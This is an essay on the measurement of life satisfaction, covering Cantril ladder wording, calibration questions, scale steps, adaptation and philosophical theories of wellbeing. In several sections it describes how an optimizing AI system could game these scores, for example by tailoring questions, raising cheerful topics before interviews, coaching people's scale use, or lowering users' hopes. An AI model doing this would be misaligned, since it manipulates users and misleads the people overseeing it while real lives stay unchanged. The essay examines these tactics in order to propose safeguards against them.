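The wording of the question can matter even more than what precedes it. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, the median answer was two points lower for the ladder than for life satisfaction. The ladder image may be part of the reason. To find out what it brings to mind, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, randomly divided 1,581 British adults into five groups. One group saw the original question, another saw it without the ladder, and a third saw it without either the ladder or the words "bottom" and "top". For the other two groups, the top of the scale was the happiest life or the most harmonious life. Everyone then described in their own words what the top of the scale meant to them.

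With the original ladder, 17.3% of the words people used were related to power or money, according to a standard psychological dictionary. Removing the ladder reduced this share by 6 percentage points, and also removing "bottom" and "top" reduced it by 10.3. With the harmony scale, the share was less than a third of the original. People who saw the ladder wrote more about being rich, while those who saw the same question without it wrote more about financial security, health and family. The difference in language was modest, and a statistical model that used the descriptions to tell the two groups apart did only somewhat better than guessing.

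Nilsson and colleagues also asked which level people would like to be on. The average was 8.4 with the ladder and 8.9 without it. Because the question was about the level people wanted, the experiment doesn't show that removing the ladder raises the scores people give their current lives by half a point. The answers do raise a difficulty for maximising those scores, because fewer than a third of those who saw the ladder wanted to be at 10, the "best possible life for you". If many people think of the top rung as a life of wealth and status, an AI system that pushed everyone towards it would take them past the level they wanted.

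In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ladder or the life-satisfaction question better reflects the rest of a person's life. Using answers from 197,036 people in 22 countries, they compared both questions with eleven other ratings, covering happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation with these ratings in every country, by between 0.026 (Israel) and 0.130 (the Philippines). Padgett and colleagues had expected the ladder to be the better guide to people's finances, but life satisfaction was better in 14 of the 22 countries.

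Padgett and colleagues conclude that life satisfaction should replace the ladder as the main single question about wellbeing. Their data don't show that the ladder's wording is the problem, because the interviewers also used the ladder image to introduce the life-satisfaction question. Life satisfaction may also have had an advantage because it belongs to the same twelve-question index as the eleven ratings, and people tend to give similar answers to questions in the same set. The choice of question still matters, because the World Happiness Report ranks countries by the ladder. Finland came top in 2026 for the ninth year running. Padgett and colleagues expect that a change of question would shift attention from countries such as Sweden to Indonesia and the Philippines. A middle-income government could therefore gain places by persuading the report's editors to switch questions, and it would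 have a respectable scientific argument for the change.

### What control of the questionnaire is worth

An optimizer is any person, institution or AI system that searches for actions that raise a score. Gallup's experiment suggests that an optimizer able to change only the questionnaire could gain about half a point by removing a bad preamble. It could do this only once, and only if the survey had such a preamble. Replacing the ladder with the life-satisfaction question might add as much as two points, judging by the medians in Benjamin and colleagues' survey, though anyone who compared the two questionnaires would notice the change.

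Tailoring the questions to each person would be harder to notice. The effect of a political question depends on what the respondent thinks, so a system that could predict people's opinions could ask the president's supporters about the president and ask everyone else about something they enjoy. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would add, but Deaton and Stone's results suggest that it would work better than any single opening for everyone, and a predictive model makes it easy to search for the best question for each person.

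Even half a point is a lot in public policy. Suppose a job-support scheme surveys participants at the start, after some questions about the government, and again at the end, without those questions. If the life-satisfaction question responded as the ladder did, the average would rise by 0.6 points even if the scheme had achieved nothing. That is more than the 0.46 points that the Treasury associates with having a job rather than not having one, and at £13,000 a point the rise would be valued at £7,800 per participant per year.

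An easy defence is to give everyone the same questionnaire and keep it unchanged between surveys, so that the optimizer can't use it to raise the score. The questions that come before the wellbeing questions have to stay fixed too. Gallup kept its health and wellbeing questions in the same order throughout, but the average still moved because the questions before them changed. The safest arrangement is to put the life-satisfaction question first, have someone other than the programme's managers control the whole interview, and test any unavoidable change on a random half of the sample before adopting it for everyone.

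None of this controls what people have been thinking about before the interview. The ladder average fell sharply around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, and Deaton suspects that such movements often reflect the news more than people's lives. In his words, measures like these "pick up the circuses but miss the bread". A government that knew the interview dates could announce good news the day before. Spreading interviews over the whole year, as Gallup did, makes that much less useful. It would protect less against an AI system that talked to respondents every day, because the system could raise a cheerful subject shortly before each interview without changing the questionnaire.

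## Calibration questions and whether two people's sevens mean the same

Two people who judged their lives alike could still give different numbers because they use the scale differently, even if everyone answered the same questions in the same order on an equally quiet news day. The terms a and b in the formula above represent this difference in scale use.

Random differences in how people use the scale would mostly cancel out in averages, but differences that correlate with something researchers want to study distort the results. The Happier Lives Institute, a non-profit research group, lists findings that have made people suspect this is happening. The French report surprisingly low satisfaction, and women report more satisfaction than men although they do worse on many objective measures. Either result could reflect differences in how people live or in how they use the scale.

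### Rating the darkness of a circle

A calibration question is one whose true answer is the same for everybody, so systematic differences between people's answers should come from scale use. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues put 18 of these questions in an online survey of Americans who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Nearly 6,000 people finished the survey, which ran in the second half of 2022. The economists analysed the 3,358 who gave the necessary background information and passed strict checks on answer quality.

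Respondents rated everything, including their satisfaction with life over the past year, on a slider from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). In the nine visual calibration questions, they rated how dark a circle was, how curvy some lines were or how large a region of an invented continent was. The other nine were vignettes, short descriptions of a situation for respondents to imagine in their own lives, such as a certain ability to remember things or a certain amount of local crime. The questions came in threes, with a low, a middle and a high case.

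Suppose three circles get average ratings of 30, 50 and 70, and one respondent rates them 40, 50 and 60. Her answers lie exactly on the line 25 + 0.5 × average rating. The slope, 0.5, is her stretch, which means she spreads her answers half as widely as the average person. The economists measure her shift at an average rating of about 60, because shift and stretch are unrelated at that level in their data. She would rate something at that level 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 55, so her shift is −5. If she then rates her life at 60, the average person would rate the same life (60 − 25) ÷ 0.5 = 70. She is therefore more satisfied than someone with average habits who answers 65, even though her answer is lower.

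This calculation only works if people's scales are related by straight lines, and in the data they approximately were. It also requires that everyone perceives the same thing when they answer a calibration question, and that people use numbers for their lives as they do for circles. These last two requirements conflict. A grey circle looks much the same to everyone, but it has little to do with life satisfaction. A vignette is closer to the subject, but people may fill in missing details from their own circumstances. Deaton had objected to earlier vignette research because people may also be unable to imagine a life very different from theirs.

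The results show signs of this problem. People who gave higher ratings on the visual questions also tended to rate their wellbeing higher, but the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. Either the vignettes capture more of the differences in scale use that affect wellbeing ratings, or satisfied people were imagining more pleasant situations.

### Who uses the scale differently

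Benjamin and colleagues found large differences between individuals. The standard deviation of the shift was 7.9 points on the slider, or about 0.8 on a 0 to 10 scale. The standard deviation of the stretch was 0.29, so 95% of people fell between roughly 0.4 and 1.6. For the same improvement, someone at the top of that range reports a gain about four times as large as someone at the bottom.

On average, married and more religious people gave higher numbers and used a narrower range of the scale. Unemployed people and those with higher incomes used a wider range, and older people gave somewhat lower numbers. But all the personal characteristics in the survey together explained only 7% of the variation in shift and 14% of the variation in stretch. Most of the differences were between people in the same group, which is reassuring for anyone comparing group averages.

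Two further results limit what a correction can do. Only about three fifths of the variation in scale use carried over from one subject to another, so calibrating with circles and memory vignettes would miss whatever is peculiar to ratings of life as a whole. Scale use also changed over time. When 2,472 of the respondents answered the same calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variation in stretch had persisted but only 55% of the variation in shift. Economists often try to remove differences in scale use by comparing each person with themselves over time, but that removes only the lasting part of the shift.

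### What the correction changes

The economists correct averages, variances and the links between wellbeing and other characteristics. They do not recommend correcting each person's answer, as in the example above, because the estimates for one person are too noisy even with 18 calibration questions, and dividing by a stretch estimated near zero gives absurd results.

| Characteristic | Life satisfaction, before | after | Freedom from anxiety, before | after |
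|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |
| Married | +9.7 | +8.9 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| One unit of log income | +5.1 | +5.1 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| One step up in religious attendance | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

The table shows their main estimates in slider points, with the other characteristics held constant. The correction makes little difference for life satisfaction but more for anxiety, where it halves the apparent benefit of attending religious services. This is because groups agree about things that people rate around 70, close to the average for life satisfaction, and disagree more about things rated around 55, close to the average for freedom from anxiety. A population with much lower average satisfaction might therefore need a larger correction than these Americans did.

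Inequality in wellbeing changed most. The variance of life satisfaction fell from 662 to between 274 and 319, depending on the method, so more than half of the apparent variance did not reflect real differences in satisfaction. About four fifths of the reduction came from random error in people's answers and one fifth from differences in how people use the scale. The satisfaction of two people who both answer 7 may therefore differ considerably, mainly because a single answer is imprecise, though large groups that both average 7 are much more likely to be alike.

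Because nobody can measure satisfaction directly, the economists tested the method on something with a known true value. They asked people to rate their own height on the slider and, elsewhere in the survey, to give it in feet and inches. With both measures in standard units, a perfect match would give a coefficient of 1. The correction raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. This is good evidence that the method removes noise and differences in how people habitually use the scale. It can't show that the method removes distortions peculiar to questions about life satisfaction, because those answers can't be checked this way.

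Two specialists reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of working papers, and both gave it 95 out of 100 (*Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being*, 2025). Caspar Kaiser, co-author of the study that linked people's ratings to their later behaviour, accepted that straight lines were a good approximation. He thought the most important result, which the economists had not emphasised, was that the correction hardly affects what predicts life satisfaction. He wrote that if this holds up, measures such as the WELLBY become more viable. He doubted that one calibration question could both look the same to everyone and elicit the scale use that matters for wellbeing. He also wanted a comparison with vignette methods and samples from other countries and more traditional surveys.

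Alberto Prati, the other reviewer, was mostly worried about the burden of adding calibration questions. National surveys have room for two or three extra questions at most, and he found it unclear how well the correction works with so few. Estimating both shift and stretch requires at least two. He suspected that the same burden explains why few large surveys have used vignettes in the past twenty years. The economists replied that they would look at this issue in particular in their revision, which will include data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative sample.

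### Whether the steps are equal

Calibration questions compare one person's scale with the average person's, so they can't detect a distortion that everybody shares. If everyone needed a much bigger improvement to go from 9 to 10 than from 5 to 6, their ratings of circles could still match perfectly. Average scores would then be misleading, because averaging treats all steps as equal.

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019) that which group has the higher average can depend on the distances between the steps of the scale. Suppose that everyone in group A answers 5, while in group B half answer 3 and half answer 6. A leads by 5 to 4.5. But the answers only establish that 6 is better than 5 and 5 is better than 3, not by how much. If the step called 6 should really count as 10, the same answers give B an average of (3 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6.5, and B leads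 by 6.5 to 5.

Relabelling can reverse the ranking here because B is ahead of A in one part of the scale and behind in another. If the better-off half of B had answered 5 instead of 6, nobody in B would be above anybody in A, and no relabelling that kept the answers in order could put B ahead. Bond and Lang added that people who give the same answer can still differ in how satisfied they are, so a policy might make most of those who answer 6 slightly less satisfied without moving any of them to 5. They argued that almost any finding from these scales can be reversed unless one makes strong assumptions about these hidden differences.

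Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that the possibility of reversing a result in principle is little evidence that it is wrong. According to the Happier Lives Institute, they found that a reversal would require very unequal steps, which they thought improbable. How unequal the steps must be depends on the finding. In the example, B takes the lead once a 6 is worth slightly more than 7, which makes the step from 5 to 6 slightly larger than the two steps from 3 to 5 combined. If the better-off people made up less than half of B, that step would have to be larger still.

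The reply needed evidence about how people use the scale, and Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) provide the most thorough so far in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. They devised an index of unevenness that runs from 0, when the steps between points on the scale are equal, to 1, when they are as unequal as possible. Their experiments indicated that people's steps are only mildly unequal, and they used the upper end of their estimate as the limit of what is plausible. They then reproduced 1,610 statistical analyses from 73 wellbeing papers in leading economics journals and calculated how uneven the steps would have to be to overturn each result.

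About 20% of the results changed sign under some plausible relabelling, and about 60% did when any relabelling that kept the order was allowed. Even 60% is well short of "almost any finding", partly because Kaiser and Lepinteur assume that hidden differences among people who give the same answer don't outweigh the visible ones, an assumption they also tested. The 20% counts every result that at least one plausible relabelling could reverse, so it is not an estimate of how many results are wrong. Results from natural experiments and those with strong statistical support were more robust than others. Of the results originally significant at the 0.1% level, about 94% stayed significant at the 5% level whatever the spacing.

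The relative sizes of effects were much less certain. The ratio between the effects of unemployment and income could change tenfold under plausible assumptions about the spacing between points on the scale. Wellbeing valuation uses such ratios, so a fixed price per WELLBY depends on the weakest part of the evidence. An official can be fairly confident that unemployment lowers satisfaction, but much less confident about how large a pay rise would make up for it.

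Other, more limited evidence suggests that the steps are roughly equal. Andrew Oswald found in 2008 that people's ratings of their height rose roughly in a straight line with their measured height. The Happier Lives Institute asked 128 people in Britain several kinds of question about the spacing of the life-satisfaction scale and found tentative support for equal steps, but warned that the pilot was too small to settle the matter.

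Researchers can also avoid some of the problem by comparing medians, because relabelling never changes which group has the higher median. The median is the answer of the person in the middle, so it doesn't measure how badly off the people at the bottom are. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed using response times. People tend to decide faster when they are far from the boundary between two answers, so the time someone takes to say 6 gives some indication of whether they nearly said 7.

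### The same number at different times

One person's 7 this year may also mean something different from the same person's 7 ten years ago. Mark Fabian, who studies wellbeing and public policy, calls this scale norming, and the title of his 2022 paper says that it undermines the use of life-satisfaction data for welfare analysis. In an online discussion of his work, he gives the example of a woman with long COVID. She can see that her life is worse than it used to be, but the scale she rates it on has also changed. If her number stayed the same, researchers who assume that scales are fixed would conclude that she has adapted, meaning that her judgement of her life has recovered. But the old and new numbers may mean completely different things.

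One reader compared her to someone whose eyes adjust to a dark room, where a candle looks bright. Fabian replied that she knows her life is worse, and that only her reporting has changed, not her perception. In the formula, that is a change in a or b, whereas true adaptation would raise q. The two look identical in a series of scores, and Benjamin and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the recovery in scores after major life events comes from a change in how people use the scale.

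Fabian considers measures of mood more robust because he thinks they don't depend on a scale in the same way. That argument is more convincing for questions about whether someone felt sad yesterday than for questions about how sad they felt. Fabian still doesn't recommend replacing life satisfaction with mood, since he thinks a good life includes struggle and fatigue that make sense to the person who chose them. Another reader suggested having people recall the best and worst times of their lives and then rate the present against them. Fabian thought this could work well for evaluating something like a transplant, but less well for young people or people in poor countries, whose best possible life may be unlike anything they have experienced.

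A shifting scale could also explain why national happiness seems so hard to raise. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country, but that a country's average happiness does not keep rising as it gets richer. On the Cantril ladder, this may be because people imagine a better life at the top as living standards rise. In slides on their research, Prati and Senik (2024) say that, if so, ladder averages are useful for comparing countries at one time but not for comparing one country with its past.

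Their remedy uses surveys that ask people to rate both their present life and their life some years ago. If the average rating of present life were 6.5 in both 1990 and 1995, wellbeing would appear to have stagnated. But if people in 1995 also rated their 1990 life a 6, they would have gained half a point on the 1995 scale. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) applied a model based on this idea to old American surveys and found that, after the correction, Americans' wellbeing had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, in line with GDP, health and education.

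Prati and Senik offer the same explanation for other puzzles, such as why Ukrainians report about as much satisfaction as before the war. In an earlier version of the paper, they also report that the corrected index reflects important changes in people's circumstances that the ordinary score misses.

But people may misremember the past, and the best evidence that they do comes from the same two researchers. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (Prati and Senik, 2022) compared people's memories of their past happiness with what they had said at the time. On average, people understated their past happiness and overstated how much it had improved. Those who were currently happy thought things had gone better than they had, and those who were unhappy exaggerated their decline. Medical Xpress (2022), a science news site, reports that French respondents recalled being less happy a year earlier than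 they had said at the time, and that American surveys showed the same pattern over five years.

The best imaginable life is unlikely to improve noticeably in a year, so the French result looks more like faulty memory than a change of scale. Rising living standards should also push everyone's memories in the same direction, whereas these errors depended on how people felt when asked. If most people in a country are fairly satisfied, faulty memory alone would make each survey show progress. Ten successive comparisons over fifty years, each wrong by 0.1, would add up to a whole point. The evidence that the corrected index tracks real circumstances counts against faulty memory as the whole explanation, but the size of the rise is less certain than its direction. The uncorrected series also depends on an assumption, that the top of the ladder meant the same in 1955 as in 2005.

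### Raising the score by changing the scale

None of these researchers tried to change people's scale use, so nobody knows how far an optimizer could move it. Raising everyone's shift by one standard deviation of its natural variation would add about 0.8 points to the national average, more than a person gains by moving from unemployment into a job. At the Treasury's price this would be worth over £10,000 per person per year, although nobody's life or judgement of it would have changed.

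Changing the stretch would take more skill, because the change has to differ between people. A larger stretch moves answers away from a point at around 60 on the slider, and a smaller one moves them toward it. For someone whose life the average person would rate at 80, increasing the stretch from 1 to 1.29 raises the answer to about 86. For someone at 40, reducing it to 0.71 also raises the answer by nearly 6 points, to about 46. The best strategy is therefore to teach satisfied people to use the whole scale and dissatisfied people to avoid its lower end. A system that talked to people individually could do this without telling either group anything false.

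Some evidence suggests that scale use can be learned. In a 2018 study cited by Benjamin and colleagues, Fernanda Márquez-Padilla and Jorge Álvarez found that countries' average wellbeing scores are related to the pass marks used in their schools. A government might encourage people to regard 5 as a failing grade, or an assistant might often remind users how badly other people live. Such reminders could also change q by lowering people's standards.

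A system that maximised average reported life satisfaction could also exploit uneven steps in the scale without changing how anyone uses it. If going from 7 to 8 took half as much real improvement as going from 2 to 3, but both counted as one point, the system would concentrate on people at 7 and neglect those at 2. Analysts can partly guard against this by reporting how many people are at or above each step as well as the average. If that number rises at every step, the result is an improvement whatever values are assigned to the steps, as long as their order is kept, though this misses changes among people who give the same answer. If it rises at some steps and falls at others, the conclusion may depend on the values chosen.

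A randomised trial does not solve the problem by itself because, as Benjamin and colleagues point out, the treatment may change how people use the scale. Researchers can correct for this by asking both groups calibration questions after the programme. If participants rate their lives 8 slider points higher than the control group does and also rate the same circles about 8 points darker, the programme has probably changed how they use numbers. If they rate their lives 8 points higher and the circles 2 points darker, most of the gain remains. This works even if a cheerful mood both inflates every answer and makes life better, because the correction removes only the increase that also appears in the circle ratings. Asking participants to rate their own height would also work, since adults' height doesn't change during a job scheme.

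The check is weaker against an optimizer that aims at life satisfaction alone. It could persuade people that a 10 just means a good life by ordinary standards without changing how they rate circles and heights. Vignettes about whole lives would be more likely to reveal this, because people who had accepted the new meaning of 10 should rate the described lives higher too. But an optimizer that had access to the vignettes could coach people on them, so an independent body would have to write them, keep them secret and replace them often. Even then, a programme that changed how people imagine the lives in the vignettes could make the correction go wrong.

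Another possible check is to ask participants to rate their earlier life again. Someone who answered 5 before a programme and 7 after it, but who now rates the earlier life as a 7 too, has probably changed scale. Comparing the answers with a control group's removes memory errors that both groups share, but not the kind that Prati and Senik found, in which people who feel better remember the past as worse. If a programme both cheered people up and shifted their scale, this memory error and the scale shift could cancel out. Ratings of the past would then stay the same, and the whole rise would look real.

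## Lottery winners, disabled people and changing standards

People who suffer a disaster or suddenly become rich often go on to give scores close to their earlier ones. Psychologists call this adaptation. It may only change how people use the numbers, but it can also change q, the judgement behind the answer. That judgement depends on a person's life and on the standard they compare it with, and an accident or a windfall can change either.

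### The 1978 study

The most famous evidence for adaptation is a small American study, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). The psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 big winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the people from the same areas, and they took less pleasure in a list of everyday events. The psychologists suggested that ordinary pleasures seem weaker compared with the win, while the new pleasures that money buys wear off.

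The study did not show that money and paralysis make little difference in the end, though people often cite it as proof that they don't. The accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average on a scale from 0 to 5, and the controls rated theirs at 3.82. The gap equals about 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, nearly four times the drop in life satisfaction that the Treasury associates with unemployment, though the two questions differed. Readers were surprised that the victims' average was still above the middle of the scale. The study also interviewed each person only once, so it had to rely on people's memories of how happy they had been before.

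The result for the winners is weak because the groups were small, with 22 people in each. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it would have to be at least about 0.6 to be statistically significant. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converts the 1978 result into an effect of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. The data therefore fit an effect twice as large as this estimate just as well as they fit no effect.

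### Swedish winners up to 22 years later

Lindqvist and colleagues ran a far larger study, using three Swedish lottery games in which chance decided who won how much. One was Kombi, a subscription lottery that raises money for the Social Democratic Party. They matched each big winner with four non-winning players of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets that month. The other two were versions of Triss, a scratch card whose buyers can win a place on a television show, where they draw either a lump sum of $7,000 to $700,000 or a monthly income lasting 10 to 50 years. For Triss, the researchers compared people who had drawn larger and smaller prizes from the same pool.

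In 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draws, the national statistics office sent these people a wellbeing questionnaire. The covering letter did not mention lotteries, since a reminder of the win could have raised the wellbeing they reported. About 69% replied, giving 3,362 responses from players who had won a total of $277 million. The economists had published their analysis plan before they saw any answers.

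Each $100,000 in prize money raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the scale from 0 to 10. The effect did not fade, and was 0.058 standard deviations among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, though Lindqvist and colleagues warn that early and late winners may differ in other ways. Most of the gain seems to come from financial security, because the effect shrank by 73% when they controlled for people's satisfaction with their finances. Earlier research on the same lotteries found that winners spent the money slowly and cut back only modestly on work.

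The result also holds up against the objection that the steps on the scale may be unequal. To make the effect disappear, the economists had to assume that the gap in satisfaction between the 0.1th and 1st percentiles of the population was more than 100 times the gap between the 10th and 99.9th.

Happiness and mental health rose by less than half as much as life satisfaction, and neither increase was distinguishable from zero. The money improved people's judgments of their lives more clearly than their feelings, so the evidence that it benefited them is weaker if only experience matters. The study also can't show whether winners were comparing themselves with their own past or with other people, since a prize makes someone richer relative to both. If the comparison with other people matters most, giving everyone $100,000 would achieve much less than giving it to a few.

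### How much people recover

Panel surveys question the same people year after year, so researchers can follow someone from before an event until long after it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, the psychologist Richard Lucas found from such surveys that most people adapt to marriage within a couple of years and to the death of a spouse in about seven. People who divorced or lost their jobs did not, on average, return to their earlier level of life satisfaction.

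Evidence on whether people adapt to disability is mixed. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) estimated in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that people who become disabled recover about 30% to 50% of the initial loss in wellbeing, depending on the severity of the disability, but called their calculations illustrative. Lucas found large drops in wellbeing and little recovery.

| Event | Later course of the score |
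|---|---|
| Marriage | the rise is gone within a couple of years |
| Death of a spouse | mostly recovered after about seven years |
| Divorce | no full recovery |
| Unemployment | no full recovery |
| Disability | 30% to 50% recovered, or little, depending on the study |
| Lottery prize | the rise shows no sign of fading after 5 to 22 years |

Lindqvist and colleagues also compare the effect of a $100,000 prize with the effects of unemployment, marriage, divorce, widowhood and the birth of a child in British panel data. Within a year, each of these events changed satisfaction far more than the prize does in the long run. Between 5 and 17 years later, only unemployment still had a notably large effect, although the long-run estimates were imprecise. So adaptation is common but far from universal, and the data do not fit the idea that everyone always returns to a fixed level of happiness.

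Partial recovery can greatly change priorities based on life satisfaction scores. Suppose an accident lowers a person's life satisfaction by one point, and the person lives another 20 years. Without any recovery, the loss is 20 WELLBYs, or £260,000 at the Treasury's price. If half of the drop disappears soon afterwards, the loss is £130,000, and preventing the accident appears to be worth half as much. Oswald and Powdthavee addressed their paper to judges as well as economists, and a judge who awarded damages on this basis would give less to victims who coped well. Whether that would be fair depends on whether the victims' lives improved or they only changed the standards by which they rate them.

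### What a recovered score can mean

Reported life satisfaction may recover after a disability because the person's life has got better again. A woman who loses the use of her legs may move to a home she can get around in, find other work and make new friends. Her feelings may also recover even if her circumstances don't. The economist Paul Dolan argues in *Happiness by Design* that a loss fills a person's attention at first but takes up less of it later. He argues that people don't get used to chronic pain, mental illness or unpredictable loud noise because these keep drawing their attention.

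Or her life may be no better, and she now judges it by a lower standard. Suppose she answers 7 when her life just meets her standard, and one point higher or lower for each point her life is above or below it. Before the accident her life and her standard are both at 8, so she answers 7. The accident lowers her life to 5, and her answer falls to 4. If her standard then drops to 6, her answer rises to 7 + 5 − 6 = 6. Her answer has recovered two thirds of its drop, although her life is still at 5.

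A third explanation is that she has changed how she uses the scale, like the woman with long COVID in Fabian's example. The reviewer of Dolan's book wondered whether wheelchair users who answer 7 might be saying, "For someone who cannot walk, I am doing just fine." That remark fits two of the explanations. If she now measures her life against the lives of other wheelchair users, q has risen because her standard fell. If she thinks her life has got worse but takes the question to be about people in her position, q has stayed low and a has risen.

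Many findings on illness are open to all three readings. The same review reports that kidney dialysis patients, and young people who have lost a limb to cancer, show no reduction in life satisfaction on questionnaires. People with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for passing stool, rate their lives about as highly as people without one. Calibration questions can help to detect a change of scale, and so can asking people to rate their past again. Questions about feelings help too, because a person whose days are as pleasant as before has regained some real wellbeing. The review also reports that some serious disabilities have little or no effect on experienced wellbeing, which supports Dolan's explanation for those cases.

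People adapt to some changes more than others, which is also evidence that they don't simply reset their standards to match their lives. If they did, they would get used to unemployment and noise as readily as to a lost limb, and Swedish lottery winners would have raised their hopes until the money no longer satisfied them. Neither happened. Some lowering of standards probably still occurs, and it might be revealed by asking people whose scores have fully recovered how much they would give to walk again. Someone who would still give a great deal has not got back what she lost.

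### Raising the score by lowering hopes

In the example, the woman's answer would also have risen by two points if a better wheelchair, a job and a ramp at her front door had raised her life from 5 to 7. An optimizer scored only on her answers would not favor these improvements over lowering her hopes, which may cost much less. The Swedish results give an idea of how expensive improving lives can be. If a $100,000 prize raises satisfaction by 0.07 points a year for 20 years, it produces about 1.4 WELLBYs, worth less than £19,000 at the Treasury's price. For people on ordinary Swedish incomes, handing out money is therefore an expensive way to raise the score, while a conversation that lowers their hopes costs almost nothing.

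Such a conversation need not contain anything false. An AI assistant could mention how many applicants fail whenever a user thought of applying for a better job. It could bring up people who are worse off and praise users for accepting things as they are. Users' life satisfaction scores might rise while their jobs, homes and health stayed the same. Over time their lives could turn out worse than they otherwise would have, because people who hope for less also apply for less, study less and complain less. Nobody seems to have measured how far deliberate persuasion can lower people's standards. But in Benjamin and colleagues' survey, respondents gave comparisons with their own goals nearly as much weight as their usual feelings, which suggests that lowering people's goals could raise their scores.

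People sometimes benefit from lowering their hopes. A 35-year-old footballer who gives up on playing for his country and starts to enjoy coaching has probably done himself good. Whether a lowered standard is a loss depends on how it changed and whether the person would stand by the change, and a life satisfaction score doesn't measure either.

Amartya Sen made a related argument about poverty in the 1980s, in *Commodities and Capabilities* and *On Ethics and Economics*. He argued that people who have been deprived for a long time can't spend their lives grieving over it. To get by, a landless labourer or a wife with no say in her own household learns to take pleasure in small things and to want only what seems possible. Measures of happiness or fulfilled desires make these people look better off than they are, so an official who distributes help according to such measures will give them too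 little.

One of Sen's examples was a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Philosophers call preferences that shrink to fit a person's circumstances adaptive preferences. Sen concluded that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, including whether they can eat properly, read and take part in public life.

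People usually adapt to hardship only partly. Unemployed and poorer people still report lower satisfaction than others, so defenders of the score can point out that deprivation does show up in the data. But Sen's argument holds even when adaptation is partial. Suppose a factory closure has just cut one town's average score to 5, while another town, poor for generations, reports 6 although people there eat worse and die younger. A government that goes by the scores will send its money to the first town.

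Defenders of reported life satisfaction can also ask what entitles an outsider to tell a contented woman that she is wrong about her own life. Sen can accept that she is content and still hold that she is owed an education. His argument is stronger when an AI is optimizing reported satisfaction. Low hopes were a side effect of poverty in the cases he described, but an AI could lower people's hopes deliberately to raise their scores.

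### Satisfaction as the whole of wellbeing

Some philosophers would deny that the contented person is missing anything. On the life-satisfaction theory of wellbeing, a life goes well for someone to the extent that they judge it to be going well. Plant (2023), in *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*, considers Wayne Sumner perhaps its leading proponent. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner wanted a theory that makes a person's own point of view the authority on whether her life is going well for her.

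Sumner, though, counted a satisfied judgement only if it was authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. If someone is satisfied only because she doesn't know that her partner is unfaithful, and would be deeply dissatisfied if she found out, her life is not going well. The judgement must also be her own, formed in a normal way and without anyone manipulating her.

These conditions give Sumner an answer to many of Sen's cases. A wife who has never learned that women elsewhere own property, or whose family trained her from childhood to expect nothing, may be satisfied without being informed or autonomous. On Sumner's theory, a system that raised people's satisfaction by hiding bad news or manipulating them would not raise their wellbeing. The theory therefore supports maximising reported scores less than it first appears to, because surveys count answers from deceived and undeceived people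 the same.

Daniel Haybron, another philosopher of happiness, doubts that life satisfaction deserves so much authority. One reason is that few people have a settled idea of what matters to them and how to add it up. A life contains very different things, such as a close family and a dull job, so any single verdict on it will be partly arbitrary, even from the person's own point of view. His other reason is that satisfaction measures whether a life is good enough, not how good it is. A person may think her life is going badly but still be satisfied because things could be worse.

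Plant considers neither doubt a serious threat to the theory. If people are the authorities on their own lives, they may add things up however they like and decide for themselves what counts as good enough. He notes that between 96% and 99% of people manage to answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and that different answers go with different behaviour. To the objection that someone could regard her life as going badly and still be satisfied with it, he replies that on this theory she would be contradicting herself.

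These replies defend the theory better than they defend using the score as a target. If a person's way of judging her life as a whole is partly arbitrary, she could sincerely reach several verdicts from the same facts, and an optimizer can steer her to the highest. Haybron's second doubt fits the woman in the wheelchair rather well. She may believe that her life is worse than it was and still be satisfied, because she now thinks it is good for someone in her situation.

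### Plant's objection

Plant's own objection is that the theory makes wellbeing whimsical. He imagines someone who decides one day that all that matters is having studied some philosophy. She has, so according to the theory her life is going as well as it could. The next day she decides that only being King of England matters, and her life is suddenly going as badly as it could, though only her opinion has changed. If the theory is true, everyone could reach maximum wellbeing just by changing their minds, and it would be foolish not to.

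The same reasoning applies to governments. Officials who care about life satisfaction usually try to improve incomes, health and employment. If people's judgements are all that matters, Plant asks, wouldn't it be easier to leave conditions alone and encourage people "to take a rosier view"? He intends this as a reason to reject the theory, but an optimizer that aimed at the score would consider doing it.

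Sumner's conditions do not answer the first part of the objection. Someone who knows all the relevant facts and has not been manipulated can still decide that her life is going well because Paris is the capital of France. Haybron thought that even a committed subjectivist would find something wrong with a judgement based on such an irrelevant fact. But Plant replies that subjectivists can't rule it out without telling people what ought to matter to them, which would mean that people are no longer the authorities on how well their own lives are going.

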